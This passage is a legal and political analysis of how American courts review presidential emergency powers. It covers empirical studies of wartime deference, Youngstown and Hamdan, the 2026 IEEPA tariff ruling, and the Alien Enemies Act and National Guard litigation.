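Epstein and colleagues count the war in Afghanistan as ending in March 2002, while Howell and Ahmed count all of October 2001 to December 2007 as wartime. This choice could affect the results. If the September 11 attacks made the justices more deferential for only a year or two, *Hamdi*, *Hamdan* and *Boumediene* were all decided after the effect had passed, although American troops were still fighting.

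Howell and Ahmed also compared cases that the Court decided in the three to five months before and after each war began. Justices were 26 to 36 percentage points more likely to vote for the government after the start than before it. Yet over whole wars, they found no effect in government cases in general. Both results would make sense if deference rose when a war began and soon faded. Public opinion follows a similar pattern. According to Epstein and colleagues, the jumps in a president's popularity that follow international crises have lasted between five and 41 weeks.

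But these comparisons rest on only about 45 to 90 cases each, and a further check casts doubt on whether war caused the gap. Howell and Ahmed still found a gap of 20 to 25 points when they looked only at cases heard before the war began. If the justices had already voted on most of those cases, as Epstein and colleagues' account of the Court's habits implies, the war can hardly have caused the gap. Some other difference between cases the Court decides quickly and cases it decides slowly may be responsible.

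The evidence is weaker for the end of a war. The government did 14 to 24 points worse in statutory cases just after a war ended than just before, but only one of the three estimates was statistically significant even by a loose standard. The estimates are some evidence against the ratchet theory, which predicts that the government will keep its gains, but Howell and Ahmed say they do not rule it out.

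### How a flat win rate can hide deference

Win rates depend on which cases reach the justices as well as on how they vote. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people bring 100 challenges to government measures in peacetime. The government wins 40 percent of the 50 strong challenges and 80 percent of the 50 weak ones. Then a war begins and the justices become more deferential, so the government would win 54 percent of strong challenges and 90 percent of weak ones.

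| Situation | Strong challenges heard | Government wins | Weak challenges heard | Government wins | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 50 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 60% |
| War, everyone still sues | 50 | 27 | 50 | 45 | 72% |
| War, most people with weak cases stay home | 50 | 27 | 10 | 9 | 60% |
| War, judges no more deferential, government gives way in half the strong cases | 25 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 67% |

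If everyone still sued, the government's win rate would rise by 12 points and a researcher would notice. But lawyers can see that the justices have changed, and they may advise clients with weak cases not to sue. If 40 of those 50 clients don't sue, the government wins 36 of the remaining 60 cases, or 60 percent, as in peacetime. The government's overall win rate stays the same even though the justices have become more deferential to it in every kind of case.

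The error can also go the other way. In the last row, the justices are no more deferential than before, but the government's win rate rises to 67 percent because officials avoid defeat by releasing a prisoner or withdrawing an order when the challenge is strong. They did something similar when they moved José Padilla to a civilian jail before the justices could hear his case. Overreaching by officials would lower the win rate, as Lawson noted.

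Both teams checked whether war changed the kinds of cases that reached the Court. Epstein and colleagues supposed that overzealous wartime policing would send the Court more extreme searches, so they scored search cases by facts such as whether officers had a warrant or entered a home. They found no detectable difference between wartime and peacetime cases. But too few of the searches were related to a war to test those cases separately.

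Howell and Ahmed tracked whether a sample of appeals court rulings reached the Supreme Court. The losing side asked the Court to review 43 percent of wartime rulings and 46 percent of peacetime ones, and the justices agreed to hear 11 percent of the wartime requests and 8 percent of the peacetime ones. These differences are too small to mean much. This kind of check would probably detect the loss of 40 cases in the third row of the table. It would miss a change in the kind of case, for example if 40 strong challenges to harsh new measures replaced the 40 weak ones. Because the sample begins with appeals court rulings, it can't include people who never sued.

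### Lower courts, interim orders and cases nobody brings

The Supreme Court decides a tiny share of federal cases, and the evidence from the courts below it suggests the opposite pattern. According to Howell and Ahmed, Tom Clark's 2006 study of noncriminal cases in the appeals courts found no extra deference in wartime and some evidence that judges ruled against the government more often. Clark did not separate the cases that mattered to the president, so his result may resemble Howell and Ahmed's finding for government cases in general. His study also has the same selection problem as theirs. These studies do not establish whether trial judges behave like justices.

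Counting Supreme Court decisions also gives a strange picture of Guantánamo. *Boumediene* counts as one defeat for the government, but the later appeals court rulings that made it much harder for prisoners to win don't count, and neither does the Supreme Court's refusal to hear Adnan Latif's case.

Epstein and colleagues included only cases that the justices decided with a signed opinion after oral argument. This also excludes interim orders, such as an unsigned order that lets a policy continue while the lawsuit goes on. If the justices sided with the government in interim orders during an emergency and ruled against it in signed opinions two years later, studies using these methods would include only the government's defeats.

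The studies also measure wars and military crises, not declared emergencies as such, so a sanctions emergency that a president declared in 1985 counts as peacetime. Researchers have since counted rulings on pandemic restrictions in many countries, but Epstein and colleagues' data stop in 2002 and Howell and Ahmed's in 2007. Neither dataset shows how the justices treat a president who declares an emergency over trade or the power grid.

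Counts of rulings leave out people who never went to court, who may be the majority of those affected. Most of the Japanese Americans whom the government sent to camps never sued, and the Supreme Court decided only four cases about their treatment during the war. A data set of 3,344 cases gives each of those four the same weight as a case about the search of one man's car.

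## Why do courts ask what Congress authorized?

A judge ruling on an emergency measure can often avoid deciding how great the danger is or what rights a prisoner has by asking whether Congress gave the president the power he used. The Supreme Court freed Mitsuye Endo because no statute let officials hold a loyal citizen, and it allowed the detention of Yaser Hamdi, subject to a hearing, because Congress had authorized the use of force. The law professors Issacharoff and Pildes (2004) argue in *Between Civil Libertarianism and Executive Unilateralism* that American courts have usually worked this way in a crisis.

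Issacharoff and Pildes find that judges in wartime have regularly asked whether Congress and the president acted together. Judges usually accepted measures that both had approved, however harsh, and usually ruled against the president when he acted alone. Civil libertarians and supporters of unilateral executive power, by contrast, both tend to assume that courts have done little in wartime.

This process-based review is appealing because Congress and the president answer to different voters, so a measure that both support has passed two political tests. Issacharoff and Pildes wonder whether such review would suit parliamentary countries, where the same party usually controls both the government and the legislature.

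### From *Milligan* to the Second World War

The justices ruled unanimously for Lambdin Milligan but disagreed about why. Five held that not even Congress could have authorized his military trial while the civilian courts were open. The other four, led by Chief Justice Salmon Chase, thought Congress could have done so. They considered the trial illegal because Congress had passed a law that let the army arrest such people but, by implication, not try them.

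Issacharoff and Pildes think Chase's view won in the end. Few people minded Milligan's release, but the majority's claim about Congress caused an uproar, because Congress was preparing to put the defeated South under military rule. When the army later arrested William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor, for a military trial, Congress repealed the law under which he had appealed to the Supreme Court. The justices unanimously accepted the repeal and dismissed his case. The case is weaker support for Chase's view than they suggest, since the justices never decided whether McCardle's trial was lawful and may simply have been afraid of Congress.

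The Second World War cases fit better. In *Hirabayashi*, the justices stressed that Congress had ratified President Roosevelt's exclusion order about a month after he signed it, and they declined to say whether he could have imposed a curfew alone. In *Quirin*, they upheld the military trial of the Nazi saboteurs because Congress had authorized such trials, and again did not decide what the president could have done alone. Issacharoff and Pildes admit that there are few such cases, but the justices have seldom accepted a president's claim that he does not need Congress's approval.

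### The steel seizure of 1952

On April 4, 1952, during the Korean War, the United Steelworkers called a national strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on April 9, after months of failed contract talks. President Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger the troops, since nearly every weapon contained steel. A few hours before the deadline, he ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running them for the government. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again 12 days later, and Congress took no action.

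The companies sued, and on April 30 a trial judge in Washington ordered Sawyer to stop. The court of appeals suspended the order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), on May 3, heard it on May 12 and 13, and ruled against Truman by 6 to 3 on June 2. The dispute had lasted 55 days, and American soldiers were still fighting when it ended.

Truman's lawyers did not claim that any statute allowed the seizure. They relied on the president's constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief. Congress had given him other options. He could have asked a court to delay the strike for 80 days under the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, but he had vetoed that law, and Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that people saw it as hostile to labor. He could also have condemned the mills under the Defense Production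 Act, which his lawyers called "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. While writing Taft–Hartley, Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes.

All six justices in the majority wrote opinions. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that the president's authority must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that Truman had authority from neither. Justice William Douglas agreed and added that the government must pay for property it takes, so only Congress, which controls federal spending, could authorize the taking. Justices Felix Frankfurter, Harold Burton, Tom Clark and Robert Jackson were more flexible. Clark thought the president has extensive power in a grave emergency but must follow the procedures Congress has laid down for that type of crisis. Burton left open what a president might do about an imminent invasion.

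Truman probably lost because Congress had already dealt with the subject, and he might have won if it had not. Chief Justice Fred Vinson and two other dissenters would have upheld the seizure because of the emergency.

Jackson's opinion became the most influential. He sorted presidential power into three levels according to what Congress had done, and these are now known as the Youngstown categories.

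| What Congress has done | How strong the president's power is | How this would apply to the steel mills |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the measure, expressly or by implication | At its greatest, because he has his own powers and those Congress gave him. A challenger is very unlikely to win. | Congress has passed a law letting him seize mills to stop a strike. |
| Neither approved nor refused | Uncertain. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events more than on legal theory. | Congress has never legislated about strikes or seizures. |
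| Refused, expressly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. | Congress has set other procedures and rejected seizure. This is what had happened. |

Jackson had been Roosevelt's attorney general and had defended Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of an aircraft plant, which Truman's lawyers relied on. Jackson thought the two cases were different. He also wrote that a judge should not treat an administration lawyer's public statements as legal authority, even if the judge had been that lawyer.

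Deciding what Congress has done can be harder than the table suggests. Congress ignored two messages from Truman, which a sympathetic judge could have taken as quiet consent. The majority instead gave weight to an amendment that Congress had rejected five years earlier. Other justices might have concluded that Congress was silent.

*Youngstown* passes all four tests of a meaningful check. The Court ruled on whether Truman had the power, and it ruled against him during the war. Truman returned the mills at once, and the workers went on strike for 53 days. None of the justices in the majority had to say that he was wrong about the danger.

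### *Hamdan* and the reply from Congress

*Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) is a fair test of Issacharoff and Pildes's account because they published it two years before the decision. Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni, had been Osama bin Laden's driver. The Bush administration planned to try him for conspiracy before a military commission that President Bush had created by order in November 2001. The commission's rules allowed officials to exclude Hamdan from parts of his trial and use evidence he had never seen.

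The justices ruled 5 to 3 for Hamdan. Congress had allowed military commissions but required them to follow the ordinary rules of military courts as far as practicable and to obey the law of war, including the Geneva Conventions. Bush's commissions did neither. The majority found nothing in the September 2001 authorization of military force that changed those limits. They did not decide whether a president could set up commissions if Congress had said nothing, because a president could not ignore limits Congress had validly set. Justice Anthony Kennedy relied on Jackson's categories, and Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that the president was free to ask Congress for the authority he wanted.

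Bush did so, and less than four months after the ruling he signed the Military Commissions Act of 2006. It authorized the commissions, made conspiracy an offense they could try, and barred prisoners from relying on the Geneva Conventions in court. It also contained the habeas ban that the Court later struck down in *Boumediene*. A critic could say the ruling merely led Congress to approve most of what Bush had been doing alone.

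But the Act did give defendants the right to examine and answer the evidence against them, after several senators from Bush's own party refused to let prosecutors use evidence the accused could not see. In 2008, a jury of officers acquitted Hamdan of conspiracy and convicted him of supporting terrorism. He received credit for the years he had already spent in custody and was back in Yemen within months. An appeals court threw out his conviction in 2012.

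### The tariff case

In February 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over drugs coming from Canada, Mexico and China, and in April he declared another over "large and persistent" trade deficits. He used IEEPA to impose tariffs in response to both. The drug tariffs were 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods. The trade deficit tariffs were at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent.

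Five small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade, which hears disputes over tariffs, and two other small businesses sued in Washington, D.C. The trade court ruled against the president in May 2025 and an appeals court agreed in August, but the tariffs stayed in force during the appeals. On February 20, 2026, a little over a year after the first tariff order, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

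The statute lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency, and the government argued that a tariff regulates imports. Chief Justice John Roberts gave several reasons for rejecting this, and five other justices agreed with them:

- Tariffs are taxes. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and the government admitted that a president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime.
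- IEEPA lists nine things a president may do, such as block, prohibit or regulate transactions, and does not mention tariffs or duties. When Congress allows a president to set tariffs, it normally says so and sets limits.
- The power to regulate does not usually include the power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission regulates trading in securities, for example, but even the government agreed that it cannot tax it.
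- IEEPA also lets a president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. If "regulate" included taxing, part of the statute would be unconstitutional.
- No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly half a century.

The government also argued that a president who can ban imports entirely must be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The majority replied that a tax differs in kind because it raises revenue.

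Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, in an argument that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. Under that doctrine, an executive claim to a power of vast economic or political significance needs clear authorization from Congress. The Court had used it in 2023 to stop President Biden from canceling $430 billion in student loans under an emergency statute, and had reasoned similarly in 2021 when it ended a pandemic ban on evictions. The government claimed that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, which suggested that much more was at stake this time. It asked for an exception for emergency statutes, arguing that Congress writes them broadly on purpose.

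Roberts refused, repeating Jackson's remark that emergency powers tend to kindle emergencies and noting that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force. If, as the government claimed, no court could review the declaration itself, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop a president who had these powers. Roberts doubted that Congress would have agreed to that in vague wording.

The remaining justices disagreed about how much of this was necessary.

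| Justices | Does IEEPA authorize tariffs? | Does the major questions doctrine matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Yes, even for an emergency statute and even though tariffs affect foreign affairs |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | No need for it, because an ordinary reading of the statute gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It should not apply to a foreign affairs statute like this one |

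Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent, which Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, treated tariffs as a traditional way to regulate imports. He noted that in 1975, two years before Congress passed IEEPA, an appeals court had upheld a 10 percent surcharge that President Nixon imposed under an older law with the same wording. The majority answered that a single ruling by a specialized court on a small, temporary tariff did not settle what the words meant. Thomas wrote separately that Congress may give the president most of its powers, including power over tariffs.

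Gorsuch pointed out that Justice Elena Kagan and her two colleagues had read broad statutes generously when a Democratic administration used them for vaccine rules and student loans. He could have made much the same criticism of the dissenters, who had voted to limit Biden's emergency powers. Party loyalty does not fully explain the result, since three of the six justices who ruled against Trump were Republican appointees, including two he had appointed.

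Roberts ended his opinion by writing that the justices "claim no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs". The majority accepted the president's finding of danger without asking whether the trade deficit was an emergency, but still ruled against him.

### New tariffs and slow refunds

President Trump replaced some of the tariffs on the day he lost, using Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which permits a surcharge of up to 15 percent for up to 150 days. According to the National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs; Temporary Section 122 Surcharge Now Applies* (2026), he set the surcharge at 10 percent from February 24, with exemptions for some goods, to end on July 24 unless Congress extended it. He also kept existing tariffs on steel, cars and other goods under a national security law, and his administration announced faster investigations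 of major trading partners under a law on unfair trade practices.

The Supreme Court did not say how the government should return the money it had already collected. More than 330,000 importers had paid $166 billion, according to the National Law Review's *IEEPA Tariff Refunds* (2026). On March 4, Judge Richard Eaton of the trade court ordered the customs agency to refund all importers, including those who had never sued. Two days later, he suspended the order because the agency said its computers could not handle so many claims.

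The refund dispute depends partly on *Trump v. CASA*, the 2025 ruling that limited injunctions. Holland & Knight's *Court Of International Trade Orders Nationwide Tariff Refunds* (2026) explains why Judge Eaton thought the ruling did not bind him. His court gets its powers from a different statute than ordinary trial courts, and it alone hears challenges to tariffs. The government said that importers had to file a claim in his court to get a refund, and that over 2,000 companies had done so. On that view, more than 99 percent of the importers who paid had not yet taken the required step.

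The government appealed. ABC News' *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026) reported that in August its lawyers said Eaton had overstepped his authority. Businesses argued that a court with nationwide jurisdiction over trade can order refunds for importers who never sued, according to Law360's *Cos. Say Trade Court Can Issue Nationwide Tariff Refunds*. Meanwhile, the customs agency was introducing its refund system in stages, and it delayed one stage to make sure the system would not disturb other duties. Rogelberg's *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (2026) reported that in November lawyers for a class of importers asked for an order that would automatically refund everyone eligible.

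Importers may have to wait much longer for their refunds. When the trade court ordered refunds of an unlawful harbor tax, the customs agency took four years to publish a procedure and eventually paid out about $730 million. The tariff refunds could total more than 200 times that amount. Many small companies can't afford to wait years for money the government should not have taken, so the ruling helps future importers more than those who already paid the tariffs.

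### How good a check is it?

Asking what Congress authorized avoids much of Posner and Vermeule's criticism of judges, who may know little about threats but do know how to read statutes. This may be why judges will ask the question during a crisis, as they did in *Youngstown*. A mistake is also easier to correct, because Congress can change a statute but cannot overrule a constitutional decision. If the justices had misjudged how badly the army needed steel, Congress could have authorized the seizure the next day.

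Posner and Vermeule could answer that Congress is often too slow or too divided to fix such mistakes, so a president who waits for a new law may act too late. This objection is stronger for a surprise attack than for a trade deficit that has lasted for decades.

The method does little for people whom both Congress and the president want to harm. Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's orders against Japanese Americans, so Gordon Hirabayashi lost. Issacharoff and Pildes concede that the internment powerfully shows how agreement between the two branches can fail to protect people. Only a court willing to enforce rights against both branches could have helped Hirabayashi. The Supreme Court later did so for the prisoners at Guantánamo in *Boumediene*.

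Judges can also find approval where Congress gave none. In January 1981, the United States agreed to move Iranian assets out of American banks, end lawsuits against Iran in American courts, and send the claims to an international tribunal in order to free the American hostages in Tehran. The engineering firm Dames & Moore had sued Iran for more than $3 million and obtained a court order holding Iranian assets as security. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled against the firm.

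The justices held that IEEPA let the president cancel the firm's hold on the assets. They admitted that neither IEEPA nor any other statute authorized him to suspend the lawsuits, but they upheld that too, partly because Congress had long accepted presidents' settlements of claims against foreign governments. The law professor Harold Koh objected that the Court had reversed *Youngstown*'s reasoning in 1981 by treating Congress's failure to approve as consent, when the justices in 1952 had treated it as a refusal. He thought the lesson for presidents was to act first and look for an old statute afterwards. In 2026, the majority called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow", so it may now be less useful to presidents.

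The same problem could explain the government's wartime advantage in the statutory cases Howell and Ahmed studied. If judges read statutes more generously when they are afraid, they can defer to the executive while appearing only to interpret the law.

Issacharoff and Pildes reply that even a pretense of approval can be healthy. As long as judges insist that the president needs authorization from Congress, Congress can stop him by passing a clearer law. But the president can veto that law, and he then needs only 34 senators to sustain the veto and keep his power. Issacharoff and Pildes suggest that judges might treat a vetoed measure as a refusal by Congress, though they knew of no case on this question. The two resolutions against the border emergency that President Trump vetoed in 2019 were such measures.

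A rule that Congress must speak clearly deals with this problem better, because it makes the president go to Congress for a new law when the old one is vague. It is uncertain how often the justices will apply the rule. In the student loan case, six of them rejected an exception for emergencies, but only three applied the rule to tariffs. The power grid order of August 2026 affects both American utilities and foreign suppliers, so lawyers would argue about whether it concerns domestic policy or foreign affairs.

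Finally, a president who loses under one statute can try another. Kavanaugh predicted that Trump could reimpose most or all of his tariffs under other statutes. But those statutes give him less power. Under IEEPA he had claimed he could tax any product from any country at any rate for as long as he liked, while Section 122 let him charge at most 15 percent for 150 days. The other tariff laws require investigations or official findings before he can act, and these take time and give importers something to challenge in court.

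## Will a court decide whether the emergency is real?

The tariff ruling left open whether there was an emergency at all. A judge who hears a challenge to an emergency measure could ask three questions:

1. Does the danger the president describes exist?
2. Does it meet the condition that Congress wrote into the statute?
3. Does the measure deal with the danger?

American judges almost never rule on whether a danger exists. They are more willing to decide whether it fits the statute and whether the measure has anything to do with it. If the utility sued over the Secretary of Energy's order to disconnect its Chinese-made inverters, a court would be unlikely to rule on a claim that nobody has hidden remote access in foreign grid equipment. It would be more willing to consider whether a weakness the government has known about since 2020 is "unusual and extraordinary", even if somebody could have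 hidden such access, or whether disconnecting inverters that have no network connection would hinder a saboteur.

### Three older rulings

During the War of 1812, President Madison called on New York's governor for militia. Jacob Mott, a private, never reported. A court-martial fined him $96, and a deputy marshal named Martin seized his goods to cover it. Mott sued to get them back and won in New York's courts, but in *Martin v. Mott* (1827) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. An act of 1795 let the president call out the militia if the country was invaded or in imminent danger of invasion. The justices held that the president's decision on whether either condition was met was "conclusive upon all other persons".

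Justice Joseph Story's opinion, reprinted on Justia, gives several reasons for leaving the decision to the president. Soldiers who stop to weigh the evidence for an order may give the enemy time to succeed. The president may be relying on secrets, or on reports that would not count as proof in court. If he abuses the power, voters and Congress can deal with him. Story also thought the act left the matter to the president's own opinion, but its phrase "as he may judge necessary" is about how many men to call up.

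Berns-Zieve (2016), in *Martin v. Mott and the Establishment of Executive Emergency Authority*, traces the modern approach to emergency power back to this case. The case was easy because nobody could doubt the danger. The governor issued the second of his two call-up orders five days after British troops burned Washington. Mott was also a soldier refusing an order, which threatens army discipline in a way that a state's lawsuit against the president does not.

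In a dispute over rents, however, the Court was willing to question whether an emergency still existed. In 1919, when war workers had crowded Washington, D.C., Congress created a commission to control rents there, and the justices later upheld the law as an emergency measure. In 1922, the commission cut rents at the Chastleton apartment house, and its owners argued that the emergency was over. In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a court "is not at liberty to shut its eyes to an obvious mistake" when a law's validity depends on the facts it declares. The Court sent the case back for a trial judge to find out what conditions had been in 1922. If the emergency had passed by then, the law no longer applied.

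A week later, according to the Congressional Record (1924), the House was considering new text declaring that the emergency "still exists". The ruling is the clearest American authority for letting judges decide that an emergency has ended, but it is weaker than it looks because judges in the 1920s examined economic laws much more closely than they do now, and because the danger was a housing shortage, which a court can measure by counting vacant apartments.

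*Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) falls between these two. In 1931, after overproduction in East Texas had cut the price of oil to about ten cents a barrel, Governor Ross Sterling declared martial law in the oil field. According to Texapedia's *Governor Ross Sterling*, the National Guard shut the wells down and later reopened them under quotas. Time's *Courts & Oil* reported that Sterling had to defy a federal court to do this, and that the price rose to more than a dollar after he and Oklahoma's governor stepped in.

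Texas relied on *Martin v. Mott*. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes agreed that a governor has the final say on whether he needs troops to enforce the law, and that he must have a "range of honest judgment" about how to put down violence. But Hughes said courts could decide whether a governor had exceeded those limits. The Court ruled unanimously against the governor because there was no riot to suppress and he had used the troops to limit oil production. Hughes did not have to say that the governor was wrong to declare an emergency.

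### The border wall

In February 2019, after a 35-day government shutdown, Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion for border barriers, about a quarter of what he wanted. He declared an emergency at the southern border, which let him use a statute on military construction to spend another $3.6 billion. At the announcement he said, "I didn't need to do this," and explained that he wanted to build the wall faster.

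Judges mostly left the border emergency declaration alone, despite strong evidence that the emergency was not urgent. In 2020, Judge Trevor McFadden in Washington held that whether there was an emergency is a political question, meaning one the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. Challengers had more success arguing that the border wall did not meet the construction statute, which required projects to be military construction and necessary to support the armed forces. In October 2020, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the walls met neither requirement because they mainly helped the Border Patrol, a civilian agency.

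The ruling had little effect. The government kept building during its appeals, and in a separate Texas case the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the challengers had no standing to sue. President Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office.

### Can a gang invade the country?

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president detain and deport citizens of a hostile nation. It applies when Congress has declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion" and the president proclaims it. Before 2025, presidents had used it three times, always in declared wars. On March 14, 2025, President Trump invoked it against Venezuelan members of Tren de Aragua, a gang that he said was invading the United States at the direction of Venezuela's government.

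The next day, the government flew more than 100 men to El Salvador under the Act, although a judge in Washington had ordered it to turn the planes around. They spent four months in a prison there before an exchange sent them to Venezuela. That April, the Supreme Court lifted the judge's orders by 5 to 4 in *Trump v. J.G.G.* MS NOW's *Supreme Court splits 5-4 to grant Trump emergency relief* explains that the majority required detainees to file habeas petitions where they were held, and the government to give them enough notice to do so. All nine justices agreed that detainees could have a judge review their removal, but they did not decide whether there was an invasion.

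Detainees in Texas tested the notice rule within days. Their lawyers asked for an emergency order at 12:34 a.m. on April 18, and less than 24 hours later the Supreme Court told the government not to deport anyone in the group. In May, in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, the justices held that a day's notice was too little. They barred removals under the Act while the case continued, but allowed the government to deport the men under ordinary immigration law. They sent the question of whether the Act applied back to the Fifth Circuit.

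In September 2025, a Fifth Circuit panel ruled 2 to 1 for the detainees. According to *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals* (Kudrin and Thomas, 2025), the majority held that the Alien Enemies Act's conditions were not met even on the government's own facts. The majority could therefore rule against the president without disputing his account of what the gang had done. The ABA Journal noted that several trial judges had already ruled the same way. A Trump-appointed judge in Pennsylvania, however, had found that the gang's actions could count as a predatory incursion.

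The full Fifth Circuit set the panel's ruling aside and heard the case again in January 2026. Eakin (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Appears Divided On President's Alien Enemies Power* that the judges seemed divided. On August 13, in *W.M.M. v. Trump* (2026), the court dismissed the appeal as moot without ruling on the merits, because the government had deported all three named detainees under ordinary immigration law. No judge had certified the case as a class action, so the court had no remaining party to whom it could grant relief.

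Stephen Vladeck's *The End of the Alien Enemies Act Litigation?* argues that the government deliberately made these cases moot to avoid losing them. He counts the episode as a defeat for the president because the government does not appear to have deported anyone under the Act since March 15, 2025. La Opinión's *Corte frena desafío a la ley que Trump invocó para deportar inmigrantes* (2026) reported that the detainees' lawyers say the Supreme Court's injunction remains in force. Judges stopped the deportations by requiring notice and a hearing, but the proclamation still stands and a later president could cite it.

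### The National Guard in three cities

In June 2025, President Trump took command of 4,000 members of the California National Guard after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles. He used a statute that allows this during an invasion, during a rebellion or the danger of one, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Governor Gavin Newsom sued, and Judge Charles Breyer ruled in Newsom's favor within days.

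The Ninth Circuit suspended Breyer's order a week later in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025). It rejected the government's claim that no court could review the president's decision, but it told judges to accept any "colorable assessment of the facts and law within a 'range of honest judgment'". A colorable assessment is one that is at least plausible. The phrase "range of honest judgment" came from *Sterling*, where it described a governor's choice of methods for suppressing violence, but the three judges applied it to whether the conditions for calling up troops existed. Some protesters had thrown concrete at officers, and the judges found this enough to show that the president could plausibly think he was unable to enforce the law.

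When Trump sent troops to Portland in autumn 2025, Judge Karin Immergut found that the protests there came nowhere near justifying the deployment. A different Ninth Circuit panel disagreed, 2 to 1, in *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025). The panel had relied partly on figures that the Justice Department later admitted were false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). The court agreed to rehear the case with more judges. In a December statement (Ninth Circuit, 2025), Judge Jay Bybee, a George W. Bush appointee, urged the court to rethink the deferential test because the Constitution's framers had been wary of sending troops into a state that objected.

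An appeals court in Chicago refused in October to let the government deploy the Guard. It gave the president great deference under the test but still found too little evidence. One of the three judges was a Trump appointee. The government went to the Supreme Court, which asked both sides who "the regular forces" are. Both had assumed that the term meant civilian officers, such as immigration agents.

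On December 23, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against the president in *Trump v. Illinois*. Five of the six justices reasoned that the phrase "regular forces" probably means the regular military, so a president can call up the Guard only if the military is unable to enforce the law. This condition applies only where the military has legal power to enforce the law, but the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids soldiers to do so, and the president had not cited an exception that applied. The justices did not have to decide how violent the protests had been, and they expressly left open whether courts may review a president's findings under this or any other statute.

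Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that Illinois had given up this argument in the lower courts. He wanted to decide the parties' actual dispute, whether civilian officers could enforce immigration law in Chicago, and he would have accepted the president's answer. His objection shows how far the majority went to find a legal question that let it avoid the facts.

The ruling was only an interim order, but it changed what the government did. The Ninth Circuit asked why the government should still control California's Guard. On December 31, government lawyers dropped their request to keep control, and Trump announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland (Davis Vanguard, *Trump Administration Concedes Court Battle over California National Guard*, 2026). He claimed the troops had already reduced crime, but the timing suggests the courts were the main reason.

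The government then tried to drop its appeal in the California case, but this time the court refused. RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026) explains that the judges had already heard argument and begun preparing a decision, and did not want the government to avoid an unfavorable precedent while keeping the same arguments for later. On October 23, 2026, the panel that had sided with Trump in 2025 ruled against him by 2 to 1. It defined a rebellion as a violent, armed, organized and open uprising against the government as a whole. It held that the unrest in Los Angeles was not a rebellion and that Trump's claim that it was one fell outside the range of honest judgment.

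Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* reported that the dissenter, Judge Mark Bennett, thought the court should have let the government withdraw. The different outcome in the Fifth Circuit has a legal explanation. The detainees there had left the country and the court could no longer help them, whereas the California judges still had an injunction to uphold or lift. The effect, though, is that the government avoided a binding ruling on "invasion" but not on "rebellion".

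The California ruling is probably the closest judges came to telling the president that his emergency was not real, but the argument was mostly about what "rebellion" means. The troops had left Los Angeles ten months before it, and the 2025 ruling had let them stay until then.

### Is a trade deficit "unusual and extraordinary"?

IEEPA's requirement of an "unusual and extraordinary threat" has rarely restrained a president. When a company challenged President Reagan's embargo on Nicaragua, a federal judge in Massachusetts held in 1986 that whether Nicaragua posed a threat was a political question.

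The businesses that sued over the 2025 tariffs argued that a trade deficit the United States had run for about fifty years could not be unusual. The Court of International Trade did not decide that question. It held instead that tariffs meant to correct trade deficits had to be imposed under Section 122, which President Trump later used.

The court examined the drug tariffs more closely. IEEPA allows a president to use his powers only to "deal with" the threat he has declared, and the judges took this to require a direct link between the measure and the problem. A dam deals with flooding because it holds back the water. A tariff on Canadian lumber does not stop anyone from smuggling fentanyl, although it may put pressure on Canada to stop the smugglers. The government argued that applying pressure was a way of dealing with the threat, but the judges replied that almost any measure would then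 qualify. The direct-link requirement has little force as precedent because neither the appeals court nor the Supreme Court adopted it. Both decided the case on whether IEEPA allowed such tariffs at all. The utility could still make the same argument about inverters with no network connection.

### Should judges check the facts?

Judge James Ho made the fullest recent case against review in *W.M.M.* He agreed that the appeal was moot but wanted to uphold the president's actions. He argued that because courts never ask whether Congress was right to declare war, they should not ask whether the president was right to proclaim an invasion. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the Supreme Court let the government deport a German under the Alien Enemies Act three years after Germany surrendered, reasoning that judges had "neither technical competence nor official responsibility" to decide whether he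 was still dangerous.

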